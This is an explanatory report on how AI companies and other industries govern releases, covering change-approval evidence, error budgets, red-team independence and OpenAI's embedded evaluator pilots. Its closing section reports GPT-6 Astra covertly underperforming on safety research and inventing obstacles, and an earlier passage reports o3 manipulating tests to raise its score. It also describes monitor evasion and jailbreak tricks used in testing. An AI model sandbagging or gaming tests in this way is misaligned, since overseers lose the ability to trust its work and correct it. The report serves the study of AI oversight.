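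| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | OpenAI's researchers | Chief executive or delegate, under its rules | No release | Testers without a veto can still stop a launch |
| Unreleased models, November 2026 | Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic | No release decision announced | The dispute was still going on | Some staff don't trust their executives' judgment |

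## Do separate approvals make software releases safer?

The known release decisions at AI companies are too few to compare one way of deciding with another. Companies change ordinary software far more often. *Implementing Technology Change* (2021), from the UK's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, found that the average firm in its sample made 35,000 changes to its live systems in 2019. With that many changes, researchers can study whether they fail less often when someone outside the team has to approve them.

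### Three ways to control a release

Suppose a programmer at a bank wants to change how its app calculates overdraft fees. The bank could control the release in one of three ways, or combine them.

If the bank uses outside approval, a programmer writes and tests the new code, then fills in a form that describes the change, its risks and how to undo it. The form goes to a change advisory board, a group of managers and specialists from other parts of the bank, which may meet only every two weeks. The board approves the change, rejects it or asks for more information. If the board approves it, engineers install it on the date the board has set.

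If the bank relies on peer review, a colleague on the programmer's own team reads the code and approves it or asks for corrections. A computer also tests the code, for example by calculating the fees on a thousand sample accounts. If the change passes, engineers first release the new version to perhaps 10% of customers and restore the old one if errors rise.

Before anyone proposes a particular change, the bank can set a limit on how much failure it will tolerate. While failures stay below that limit, the team can release any change, including the overdraft change, without separate approval. If failures exceed it, the team must stop releasing.

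### The DORA surveys

Much of the evidence on boards and peer review comes from DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research programme now part of Google Cloud. In DevOps, the people who write software and the people who run it work as one team.

DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019* (2019) draws on a survey of almost 1,000 people, mostly in technical jobs. They reported how often their organisation released changes, how long a finished change took to reach users, how long it took to restore service after a failure, and what percentage of changes caused a failure that needed repair. DORA sorted the respondents into four groups based on their answers. The elite group, 20% of the sample, released changes several times a day. The low group, 12%, released changes between once a month and once every six months, and typically said that about half of them failed.

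Respondents whose organisations sent significant changes to an outside board or a senior manager were 2.6 times more likely to be in the low group. At that ratio, if half of all respondents worked under such a system, about 17% of them would be in the low group, compared with about 7% of everyone else. DORA also found no evidence that formal approval was linked to lower failure rates. Its 2014 survey had a similar result. Outside approval slowed releases while "doing almost nothing to improve stability", according to Continuous Delivery's *The 2014 State of DevOps Report is here* (2014).

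DORA's explanation is that slow approval leads teams to save up changes and release them in large batches, which do more damage when they fail. The 2019 data supported this. DORA therefore recommends peer review, and argues in *Streamlining change approval* that a colleague's approval is enough for separation of duties.

The figure of 2.6 is weaker evidence against approval boards than it appears. Two of the four measures are about speed, and a board that meets every two weeks slows releases almost by definition. Failure rates matter more for safety, but DORA asked about them in broad bands, the best being 0% to 15%, so an organisation whose board cut failures from 12% to 6% would have stayed in the same band.

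The survey also can't establish whether approval boards cause failed releases. DORA observes that organisations often respond to bad releases by adding approvals, so failures may also lead to boards. If boards halved the failure rate, but only organisations with twice the usual rate set them up, the survey would find no difference. Large companies tend to have both boards and old, complicated systems, so it is hard to tell which one causes the failures. DORA also recruited people through mailing lists and social media and asked them to pass the survey on, so it mostly reached organisations that already knew about DevOps.

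In the surveys, organisations with outside approval don't report noticeably fewer failures. This is some evidence that boards don't prevent a great many failures, but it doesn't rule out a modest benefit.

DORA's newer results are hard to compare with these because DORA changed its measures and dropped the four groups, as RedMonk (2025) explained. DORA's 2025 survey of nearly 5,000 people sorted teams into seven profiles instead. According to its *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), the two best profiles, about 40% of respondents, were both fast and stable. Another 17% had stable systems but wasted much of their effort on inefficient processes.

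*Announcing the 2025 DORA Report* (Harvey and DeBellis, 2025) reported that teams using more AI in the same survey released more software but had less stable systems. Human reviewers may struggle to keep up with the extra code. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) linked the increase to programmers' adoption of AI. A board that read every change would have had twice as much to read. According to the same article, Spotify revised how it tests and monitors software and restores old versions.

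### A million logged changes

The FCA had better data on failures because it used companies' own records of more than a million changes instead of people's estimates. Overall, 1.6% of changes caused an incident, compared with 3.8% of the nearly 68,000 major changes, the kind that usually go to a board. Both rates would fall within DORA's best band. Boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some rejected none all year. The FCA questioned how effective the boards were as a check.

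Neither number proves that the boards were useless. Major changes are more complicated, so they would probably fail more often under any system. A board that never rejects anything may still do some good if teams fix or withdraw their weakest proposals before the meeting. A red team that never uses its veto may do some good in the same way.

A fairer test would compare similar changes with and without a board. Emergency changes allow a slightly closer comparison, since engineers rush them through with fewer checks. Only 1.5% of them caused a new incident. But the FCA pointed out that firms may not have logged a new incident when one was already open, and engineers may be more careful in an emergency.

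The FCA's other findings partly agree with DORA's. Firms that made smaller, more frequent releases had fewer failures. But firms that described more of their work as DevOps had slightly more failures, although the sample of 23 firms was too small to be conclusive. Firms whose arrangements for governing changes were more than a year old also did better than those with newer ones. Forrester's *The New Change Management*, based on a separate survey, reports that effective change management is associated with much more reliable systems, but that sending every change to a board is not.

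DORA would also keep boards for decisions that trade business risk against time to market, which fairly describes the decision to release Heron. The evidence counts against making the chief executive approve each small repair to Heron's ransomware filter, but it has very little bearing on whether she, or the red team, should approve the launch.

### Google's error budget

Google's engineers choose a reliability target for a service, such as working 99.9% of the time, and treat the remaining 0.1% as an allowance for failure, which they call an error budget. In a 30-day month, that budget is 43.2 minutes. They don't aim for 100% because each step closer to it costs more and users notice it less.

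Suppose a photo-sharing service has this budget. On day 3 a faulty release takes the service down for 25 minutes, which leaves 18.2 minutes. A database fault on day 12 uses another 12 minutes. On day 20 a second bad release causes a 10-minute outage, which puts the service 3.8 minutes over budget. New releases stop until day 33, when the first outage is more than 30 days old and no longer counts.

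Thurgood's *Example Error Budget Policy* (2018) sets out such a rule for an online game, with a four-week window and a count of failed requests instead of minutes. During a freeze, the team may still release fixes for security problems and the most urgent bugs. If a single incident uses more than a fifth of the budget, the team must investigate it and fix the cause. Google Cloud (2018) describes a freeze as a drastic last resort and suggests that teams first try shifting some effort from new features to reliability.

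The product manager and the engineers have little left to argue about on launch day because they had their argument months earlier, when they chose a target of 99.9% instead of, say, 99.5%, which would have allowed 216 minutes of downtime a month. Nobody knew then whose launch a freeze would delay, so it was easier to discuss what users would tolerate. The budget also gives the product manager her own reason to want careful testing, because a bad release today may prevent her from releasing next month.

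### A limit for Heron's red team

Heron's maker could try the same thing, for example by agreeing to a limit on ransomware before training ends. The red team would repeat every trick it discovers in 200 new conversations after the repair. If more than two of those conversations produced working ransomware, Heron would not go on general release.

The backup-software trick still works once in fifty tries, so the red team should expect about four successes in 200, and Heron would probably fail. The red-teamer would only have to report the count, since the rule would determine whether Heron passed. She wouldn't need a veto, or the courage to use one the week before a launch.

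But a model that exceeds the limit can still pass by luck. One that produces ransomware 2% of the time, twice the limit, has about a 24% chance of passing. If the builders can demand a fresh test whenever Heron fails, its chance of passing at least once in three attempts rises to about 55%, even if they fix nothing. The company would have to agree in advance on the number of retests as well as the limit.

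It would also have to define "working". The sales director may argue that a program that crashes on half of all computers isn't really ransomware. Under Thurgood's policy, the chief technology officer settles disputes about the calculation or about what the rule requires. So even Google's limit leaves some decisions to a person, though far fewer.

The limit also covers only the dangers the company thought of. If the red team discovers that Heron is surprisingly good at blackmail, a rule about ransomware won't stop the release, and somebody has to decide in the usual way whether to go ahead. The capability thresholds in AI companies' safety frameworks have the same weakness.

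### Microsoft's Final Security Review

Microsoft's approach keeps a person in charge of each release and gives a security specialist a good deal of power. Its 2012 guidance, *Phase 5*, describes a Final Security Review that should start four to six weeks before a product is finished. Microsoft cautions that it doesn't follow this exact process for all its products.

The security team assigned to the product carries out the review with the product team's help. A security adviser checks the list of ways someone might attack the product, looks again at security bugs the product team put off fixing, and examines the results of automatic security tools. If the product team can't meet a requirement, it asks the adviser for an exception, who may grant it if the overall risk is tolerable.

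The review has three main outcomes:

- **Pass.** The team has corrected every problem, and the adviser certifies the product.
- **Pass with exceptions.** The adviser and the team agree on a compromise. The team records what remains and fixes it in the next version.
- **Escalation.** They can't agree, so the adviser withholds approval and the team can't release the product. The team must either meet the requirements or take the dispute to senior management.

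To escalate a dispute, the adviser and the team write a joint report on the risk and why they disagree. It normally goes to the executive who runs that part of the business and the executive responsible for security and privacy. The guidance doesn't specify who prevails if those two disagree. A team that skips the review or falsely claims to have passed it fails immediately, and its executives are told.

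This is closer to letting testers decide than anything the AI companies have described. Usually, security staff examine the product and accept any tolerable risk that remains, and executives get involved only when somebody objects. At Heron's maker, the adviser could accept the one-in-fifty trick on condition that the company monitors users for repeated attempts. If the adviser refused, the chief executive would probably still get her way, but she would have to read a report that the red team had helped write.

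The adviser has an easier job than Heron's red team, though, because she can compare a product with a list of security requirements, and her team can often fix a bug completely. A list of requirements can't establish how much ransomware is tolerable.

### From software to AI models

These methods suit ordinary software partly because a company can undo most mistakes. DORA's elite group said they typically restored service within an hour. A company that hosts its own model can also bring back the old version quickly. But an error budget makes no sense for published weights. The company can't recall them, so stopping later releases wouldn't fix a mistake in weights it has already published.

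DORA's advice to release small changes often is also hard to follow with a new model. A bank can split a big project into fifty small releases, but a company can't release Heron's abilities a tenth at a time. A new model resembles the major changes that failed more than twice as often in the FCA's data. The company can at least start with a few users or switch off some functions. Filters are ordinary software, so the team can change them in small steps.

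Peer review also works less well for AI models than for ordinary software. A colleague can spot a misplaced decimal point by reading the new overdraft code, but nobody can tell from reading a model's weights that it will write ransomware, so the company depends much more on tests.

An AI model's failures are also harder to count, and a gradual release catches only those the company knows how to measure. Monitors show within minutes that a photo service has gone down, but when Heron helps a criminal, the company's records may show a satisfied customer. OpenAI's trial of the GPT-4o update had a related problem, because the users whom the update flattered seemed to like it.

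Some harms are so severe that a company hopes never to see one, so it won't have the plentiful monthly data that a photo service has on outages. A year without a disaster is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with an average of up to three disasters a year. To show with the same confidence that the average was below one in ten years, the company would need about 30 years without a disaster, and it would have replaced the model long before then. It also could not decently treat the first few disasters as an acceptable number of failures. A limit on severe harm therefore has to rely on what testers can make the model do before release, and on somebody's judgment of how that relates to the real world.

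### Who sets the limit and who can change it

People sometimes choose limits casually, even for ordinary software. Google's *Example SLO Document* sets targets for a game service. Some of the numbers came from four weeks of measurements, others were "picked by the author", and nobody had yet checked whether they matched what users cared about. That is tolerable when the worst result is a game that loads slowly. If Heron's limit of two successes in 200 were picked the same way, it would be one person's guess, even though it would look scientific.

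The red team is well placed to propose what to measure, because it knows how attacks work. But choosing the number Heron must meet is a value judgment. The chief executive could propose a number, and the board could approve it after hearing from the red team and some outsiders. If the builders chose it, they might well pick one they expected Heron to meet.

Setting the limit early helps only if it still applies on launch day. Suppose Heron scores four out of 200 on Monday and the launch is on Thursday. The chief executive could avoid overruling anyone by announcing that new evidence supports raising the limit to five, and Heron would then comply with company policy. The change might be justified, for example if criminals could already download equally good ransomware elsewhere, but its timing would be a reason to doubt it. Rules can change close to a launch. OpenAI was rewriting its safety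 framework while it prepared to release Astra, though this doesn't show that it relaxed anything.

Thurgood's policy names its author, reviewers and approver, and gives a date for revisiting it about a year later. Heron's maker could go further by letting the red team tighten a limit immediately, subject to the board's approval, and applying any loosening only to the next model. With about 110 days between major releases, a mistaken limit could hold back a harmless Heron for months. The company could let the board make exceptions if it published the old limit, the new one and Heron's score before the launch.

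## What keeps a red team's findings honest

A limit of two successes in 200 protects people only if the red team's count is accurate. Heron's maker could stay within its limit, publish the score and still release a dangerous model if a manager had persuaded the red-teamer to leave her best version of the backup-software trick out of the test.

Companies tend to answer this worry by calling their testers independent, but a team can be independent in some ways and not others. An outside firm might be free to publish anything about Heron but have only two days to test it. The company's own red team might have months to test it but need the chief executive's approval for every page it sends to the board.

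### Independence in parts

A board member or an auditor could check a team's independence by asking for evidence on five points:

- Who appoints and pays the testers, and who can dismiss them? Their contracts should show this, along with the name of whoever decides their bonuses.
- Who sets the scope? The test plan should list any tests that the team proposed and somebody refused.
- What access and time did they get? A log can show when they first and last used the model, and which versions they saw.
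- Who may edit or publish the findings? The auditor can compare the team's first draft with the final report.
- Who has to answer them? Each finding should have a written reply from someone who can act on it.

One weak safeguard can undermine the others. In 2025, the Pentagon's test office kept control of its reports but lost about half the people who wrote them.

### Incentives, competence and influence

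US bank supervisors worked on a similar problem before AI companies did. Banks use statistical models to predict, for example, which borrowers will default, and the people who build a model rarely want to hear that it is wrong. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance, known as SR 11-7, that asked banks for "effective challenge", which means criticism from objective, informed people who can identify a model's limits and get it changed.

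Bank supervisors named three conditions for challenging a model effectively. Challengers need incentives to look for faults, and these are stronger when the challengers are separate from the developers and when pay and company culture reward them for it. They need the competence to understand the model. They also need influence, which comes from formal authority, standing within the bank and support from senior managers.

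Heron's red-teamer is clearly competent, but her incentives are poor if her bonus depends on launches. If the chief executive can file her report without reading it, she has no influence and her honesty hardly matters.

SR 11-7 treated independence as a way to get the incentives right. Developers could do some of the testing, as long as someone independent reviewed it critically. It also called for a bank's control staff to have the authority to restrict a model's use. That is close to the power to block a model, and it goes further than the view that testers should only report.

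The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026 and is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It explicitly excludes generative and agentic AI, according to a summary by the consultancy Patomak, *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*, so it would not cover even a bank's use of Heron. The three conditions are still a sensible test, but an AI company would be adopting them by choice.

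### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how incentives affect testers comes from an experiment involving factories in Gujarat, in western India. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan described it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Gujarat required many polluting plants to hire an outside auditor each year to measure their emissions and send the results to the state regulator. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor and could switch to another the next year, so an auditor who reported high readings was likely to lose the customer.

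The economists worked with the regulator for two years and studied 473 plants. About half, chosen at random, moved to a new system, while the others carried on as before. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so plants could no longer shop around.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover a proper audit.
3. Engineers went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the auditors' measurements.
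4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings had been close to the engineers'.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants broke the limit on particles from their chimneys. When engineers measured the same kind of emissions, 59% of plants were over the limit. Many of the auditors' readings fell suspiciously just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied.

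Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully under the new one. So the old system's false reports didn't come just from a few dishonest firms that a careful regulator could have removed.

The plants' emissions also fell by a modest 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants. Those plants had the most to fear, because the regulator could close them and tended to save its harshest penalties for extreme cases. More honest reports reduced pollution partly because they were read by a regulator with the power to act on them.

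The economists introduced the experiment's changes largely as a package, so they couldn't cleanly separate the effect of random assignment from that of the fee or the repeat measurements. A company that copied only the easiest change might get much less of the benefit.

### Parts an AI company could copy

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, and no payment depends on the results, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). That rule is sensible, but it doesn't solve the main problem in Gujarat, because an assessor who is sure of this year's fee can still worry about being invited back next year.

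Heron's maker could deal with this by paying into a fund that several AI companies share. The fund's managers would keep a list of qualified testing firms and draw one at random for each model. The biggest obstacle is that few firms can do the work. If only three can test for biological risks and two of them are busy, only one is left and the choice is no longer random. A company acting alone could at least let a board committee choose the testers and sign contracts that last for several releases, so that the testers don't lose the next job over one unwelcome report.

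Repeating a sample of the work is easier. Suppose the red team files 30 findings on Heron and has softened six of them under pressure. If an outside group repeats the attacks behind three randomly chosen findings, it has about a 50% chance of including at least one softened finding. If it repeats nine, the chance rises to about 91%. The red-teamer wouldn't know which findings the group would pick, so she would have a good reason and an excuse to refuse if a manager asked her to soften a finding to "Medium".

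Repeating a test is a weaker check when the red team reports that its attacks failed. In Gujarat, an engineer could check a reading by measuring the same chimney again. But if the red team reports that it couldn't get Heron to help with a biological weapon, a second team that also fails may lack the same skill the first team lacked. To provide a better check, the second team would have to attack Heron in its own way, which takes nearly as much work as the original test.

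Paying testers for accuracy has the same difficulty, since nobody knows all of Heron's flaws. A bonus for each confirmed finding would reward testers for looking hard, but it might also encourage them to report fifty trivial jailbreaks instead of spending a month on a serious one.

### Outside and objective, inside and aware

A red team can also be too independent. In September 2003 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, published a report on the military's red teams and listed the usual ways they fail. Some lose their independence and the bureaucracy captures them. Others are so far from the decisions that nobody takes notice of them, or have so little contact with the people they criticise that they become "just another sideline critic". A team can also lose the decision-makers' confidence by leaking its findings.

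No organisation can avoid all the failures on that list by moving its red team further away, because preventing the first takes more distance and preventing the next two takes less. Micah Zenko, who interviewed many red-teamers for his book *Red Team* (2015), describes the ideal as "outside and objective, while inside and aware". He also thinks red-teaming achieves little unless the boss wants it and is willing to hear bad news.

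Zenko describes Millennium Challenge, a US war game in 2002 that cost about $250 million. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the enemy forces. He sent orders by motorcycle messenger so that nobody could intercept them, then launched a surprise missile attack that sank much of the American fleet. The organisers refloated the ships and put tighter limits on what his side could do. Van Riper gave up his command in protest.

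The organisers had a reasonable explanation. Thousands of troops had come to practise other things, and ending the exercise in its first days would have wasted their time. But the command running the game was also testing its own ideas about how to fight, and it could change the rules when those ideas did badly. Heron's builders have the same power if they are allowed to declare an attack "unrealistic" and remove it from the test. They may sometimes be right, so the red team should hear their reasons, but someone other than the builders should decide.

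### Days, weeks or months

However good their contract is, testers can't report problems they didn't have time to find. In July 2024 *The Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had compressed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into about a week, and had invited staff to a launch party before it knew the results. OpenAI acknowledged that the launch had been stressful but denied cutting corners.

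In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that some testers had only days to examine OpenAI's newest models. A person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly through automation.

That month METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, also said it had relatively little time to test OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, according to a summary of TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR had noticed o3 manipulating tests to raise its score and expected that more work would have uncovered better performance. OpenAI disputed that it was compromising on safety. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said that outside assessors had received early versions of o3 as well as the final candidates.

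Some testers still get little time with newer models. Apollo Research, whose *Scheming research* lists its work on GPT-6 Astra, had three days to test the model and could see its reasoning on two of them.

Suppose a team has an even chance of finding a certain flaw in two months of work, with the same chance of success each day. In three weeks its chance would be about 22%, and in three days about 3%. Automated attacks and extra staff can speed this up, but probably not twentyfold, since testers need time to learn how a new model behaves. A clean result after three days should therefore reassure whoever decides on release much less than one after two months. That person can account for the difference only if the report includes the testing dates.

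Starting outside tests earlier may help more than adding days of testing before the launch. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model couldn't have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem began much earlier in development. Outside testers who arrive in launch week also face the most resistance to a delay.

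### METR's review of an open-weight model

A reviewer can be independent in some ways but not in others. One example is METR's work on gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model that OpenAI delayed in July 2025. Few outsiders have the computing power to retrain such a model as an attacker would, so OpenAI did this itself and asked METR and others to review its method.

OpenAI limited METR's recommendations to ones that concerned catastrophic risk and that the company could carry out within 14 business days. METR didn't assess the model's overall abilities or judge whether releasing the weights was a good idea. It read an early draft of the research paper and transcripts of tests on another model, then met OpenAI's researchers.

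METR made 17 recommendations and classed six as urgent. The recommendations went to the researchers and the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI reported adopting nine and gave METR reasons for rejecting the others. By METR's count, OpenAI had fully carried out eight, including five of the urgent ones, and partly dealt with the sixth urgent one. Most publicly known release decisions do less to ensure that someone has to answer the testers.

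The sixth urgent recommendation was to publish clear criteria for deciding when a model has reached the High level. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biological and chemical risks, but it didn't share them. So METR could check OpenAI's measurements of the danger without knowing how much danger OpenAI would accept.

METR also had to submit its account of the review to OpenAI for approval. METR says the approval process changed none of its conclusions and led to one substantial edit. While discussing those same criteria, METR had mentioned differences between the draft paper and the published one, and OpenAI asked it to remove the passage because drafts are confidential. The request may have been routine, but it cost readers a detail about the one urgent point on which METR remained unsatisfied. They know about the edit only because METR disclosed it.

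According to contract excerpts OpenAI published in November 2025, its standard terms at the time required testers to get written approval before publishing anything and treated results from unreleased models as confidential. METR later accepted looser restrictions for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. It wrote a private report for each participating company, and the companies approved which of their non-public information could appear in the public one. METR didn't tie the exercise to any launch, so it had no launch deadline, but it also wasn't advising on a particular release.

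### The letter and the pilots

In September 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, the heads of several AI companies promised to let outside evaluators work inside their offices. On 12 September, Sam Altman promised "employee-like access". Six days later, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that sets out five conditions for making such arrangements credible. The signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and a former chief AI officer of the NSA.

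Other proposals followed within days. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear way to escalate disputes. According to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026), OpenAI published seven principles of its own, including time to fix a problem before an assessor publishes it. This delay makes sense for a working jailbreak, which criminals could copy, but it needs a deadline. Otherwise the company could hold back a finding by never finishing the fix.

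Apollo Research proposed organising the work around a company's own safety claims. For instance, the company would state that its monitors would catch a model that tried to sabotage them, and evaluators would try to prove or disprove that claim. On influence, the bank supervisors' third condition, Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the whole idea "may not amount to much" if the findings have little effect on real decisions.

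On 16 November OpenAI announced four pilots in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

- Apollo placed a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out its four questions: whether training encourages models to undermine their developers' control, whether tests can provoke this, whether it happens in internal use, and whether anyone would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.
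- METR would look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by reward, and set its own priorities within that run. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitors, had only preliminary agreement.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, would spend six weeks reviewing how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar faults.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, would help to monitor and debug training.

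The table compares the terms with the letter. It relies most on *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, in which Transluce published its terms in unusual detail.

| What the signatories want | What the pilots provide | Where the pilots fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluators with full editorial control, and no pay that depends on findings | Transluce takes no payment and controls its own report | OpenAI approves Transluce's staff; Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
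| Several evaluators across the main risk areas, free to disagree in public | Four groups with different specialities | The focus is on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use |
| Open methods and findings, time-limited redactions, direct contact with the board | Apollo and Transluce can explain how redactions affected their conclusions; Transluce can go straight to a board committee | Transluce can't publish results on models that are only in internal use; Apollo can't freely publish what staff tell it |
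| Protection from retaliation, and funding that survives bad findings | Transluce can appeal to the board committee over access and redactions | Transluce's published terms mention no protection from lawsuits and no guaranteed funding |
| Access equal to that of senior staff who do similar work | On-site work, with some unreleased models and their raw reasoning | OpenAI decides on requests for more; Transluce calls its access "not comparable" to an employee's |

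The third row contains both the best and the worst terms. Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board, so the chief executive can't keep them from the people who can overrule him. Transluce will also report publicly which access requests OpenAI refused. But the ban on publishing results about internal-only models covers the systems that outsiders know least about and that most worried staff at OpenAI and Anthropic in November.

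Apollo can publish something an OpenAI employee told it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal. This rule protects OpenAI from having office gossip published, but it also means that an employee who knows about a problem that left no written trace can achieve little by telling Apollo.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, was glad that OpenAI had picked credible partners without being forced to. But he argued that the pilots don't meet Altman's promise. OpenAI presented them as fulfilling its commitments under the voluntary White House Accord and didn't mention the pledge of 12 September, an omission that looked to him like a retreat. He also thought Goodfire's part resembled contract work. OpenAI had reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion,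 and Goodfire had turned it down.

Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read Slack, where staff discuss their work. Employees "help you find your blind spots", she said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, Apollo has to bring OpenAI in before they discuss anything of substance.

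OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the groups were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models, chosen to suit the claims they were checking.

OpenAI has a fair case for starting small. Opening every internal message to four outside groups at once would be a real security risk, and Transluce already expects broader access in early 2027. The limited pilot also improves on 2025, when testers needed OpenAI's written approval to publish. Transluce now has editorial control, subject to redactions. But OpenAI still decides nearly every extension. Transluce's chief executive and a member of METR's policy staff had signed the September letter in a personal capacity,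 and their organisations then accepted less than the two had called for. The organisations probably had little choice, since an evaluator that turns down such terms gets no access.

None of the pilots gives an assessor any power over a release. The timing makes it difficult even to advise on one, because Transluce's six weeks began in early December, after OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra.

Independence is harder to judge when people move between testers and AI companies. Mikita Balesni helped to found Apollo Research before he joined OpenAI, and Jasmine Wang led a team at the UK AI Security Institute before she returned to OpenAI. Such moves spread knowledge that few people have, but an assessor who hopes to work at OpenAI has a reason to soften criticism of it. Apollo excludes staff from evaluating any organisation in which they have a financial interest. OpenAI's protocol for the pilots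 also covers conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

### Three dismissals

OpenAI had dismissed Balesni, Wang and Tomek Korbak, all members of its safety staff, about six weeks before the pilots. Korbak had been METR's technical contact while it investigated the Hugging Face break-in, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation. When *The Wall Street Journal* first reported the dismissals on 1 October, OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information in violation of its policies.

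Korbak said OpenAI told him, in conversation but not in writing, that it fired him for the way he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). The other two cases seem to have been different. Wang said the company had accused her of reading an executive's email. Balesni had been working with other AI companies on keeping models' reasoning readable.

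Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied on 8 October in a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They wrote that the rules for the METR investigation were still being developed while it was under way, and that Korbak had tried to follow them as they stood. They said Wang had been given access to the executive's inbox for recruiting and had asked the IT staff to remove that access, but they failed to do so. When she accidentally opened a sensitive message, they wrote, she told the executive within minutes. They said Balesni had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them and had kept his managers informed. All three denied leaking a story about Astra to the press.

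OpenAI rejected their version the next day. It said an investigation had revealed "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the three had disclosed, according to AFP's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026). The company said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and it praised the three for their willingness to challenge ideas. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) noted that the company didn't explain exactly what they had done. OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and didn't link the dismissals to its communication with METR.

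An outsider can't tell who is right, because employers often have good reasons not to publish the details of an investigation, and people who have lost their jobs often describe their own conduct favorably. OpenAI also has a legitimate interest in secrecy. The Defense Science Board listed leaks among the things that ruin a red team, and a company that can't trust its testers will show them less.

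The dismissals can still affect other people's findings, whatever the true reason for them. A red-teamer at OpenAI who reads that a colleague lost his job over the way he talked to an evaluator may decide to tell evaluators less. Korbak and his colleagues feared this, and asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside groups. Clear rules would also help the company, because when it dismissed someone for breaking a rule, it could point to that rule.

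The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or to narrow outsiders' access. OpenAI kept working with METR and signed it up for one of the November pilots. It did restrict whom assessors may talk to, but nobody has shown that this was connected to the dismissals.

Heron's maker could reduce the suspicion by requiring a board committee to approve the dismissal of any red team member, after reading the written reasons and hearing the employee's reply. The company could still dismiss a tester who sold secrets, but it would find it harder to dismiss one because their findings had become inconvenient. When a tester was dismissed, the others would have some reason to believe that the findings weren't the cause.

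### AI systems as testers

AI models already do part of the testing, and they seem to avoid many of these problems. A model doesn't depend on a salary or hope for promotion, and a sales director can't influence it by befriending it. It can also try thousands of attacks overnight.

But the company that wants to release a model usually trains the AI that tests it, writes the tester's instructions and can replace the tester at will. If Heron's maker uses an earlier Heron as its red team, the tester may share the new model's blind spots. It may also have picked up unintended tendencies in training.

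OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that GPT-6 Astra sometimes did worse work on safety research without admitting it. After staff saw the model abandon solutions that worked and invent obstacles, OpenAI gave it matched coding tasks that differed in their stated purpose. Astra completed about 16% of the graded items when the purpose was to make models more capable, and about 10% when it was safety research. The earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had almost no gap.

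The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work. Some of the tasks involved teaching models to evade monitors, and OpenAI thinks openly refusing many of the tasks would arguably have been right. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI didn't find the exact cause, and its monitors mostly missed the behaviour.

These were research tasks, and OpenAI didn't report that Astra concealed flaws in a model it was testing for release. But red-teaming requires many similar tasks, such as writing ransomware, deceiving a filter and looking for ways around a monitor. If an AI tester secretly puts less effort into these tasks, the red team gets a clean result and has no reason to doubt it.

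A refusal does less damage than hidden sabotage because people can see it. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as research assistants in a simulated AI company. They found no confirmed sabotage, but two of the Claude models often declined to help. A red team that gets a refusal can give the job to a person or another model.

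The result for Sol also means that a company can't rely on a single check of its AI tester, because the next version may behave differently. A gap like Astra's is also easy to miss. If each graded item counted as a separate trial, a company would need about 490 items under each description to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 16% to 10% at the 5% significance level.

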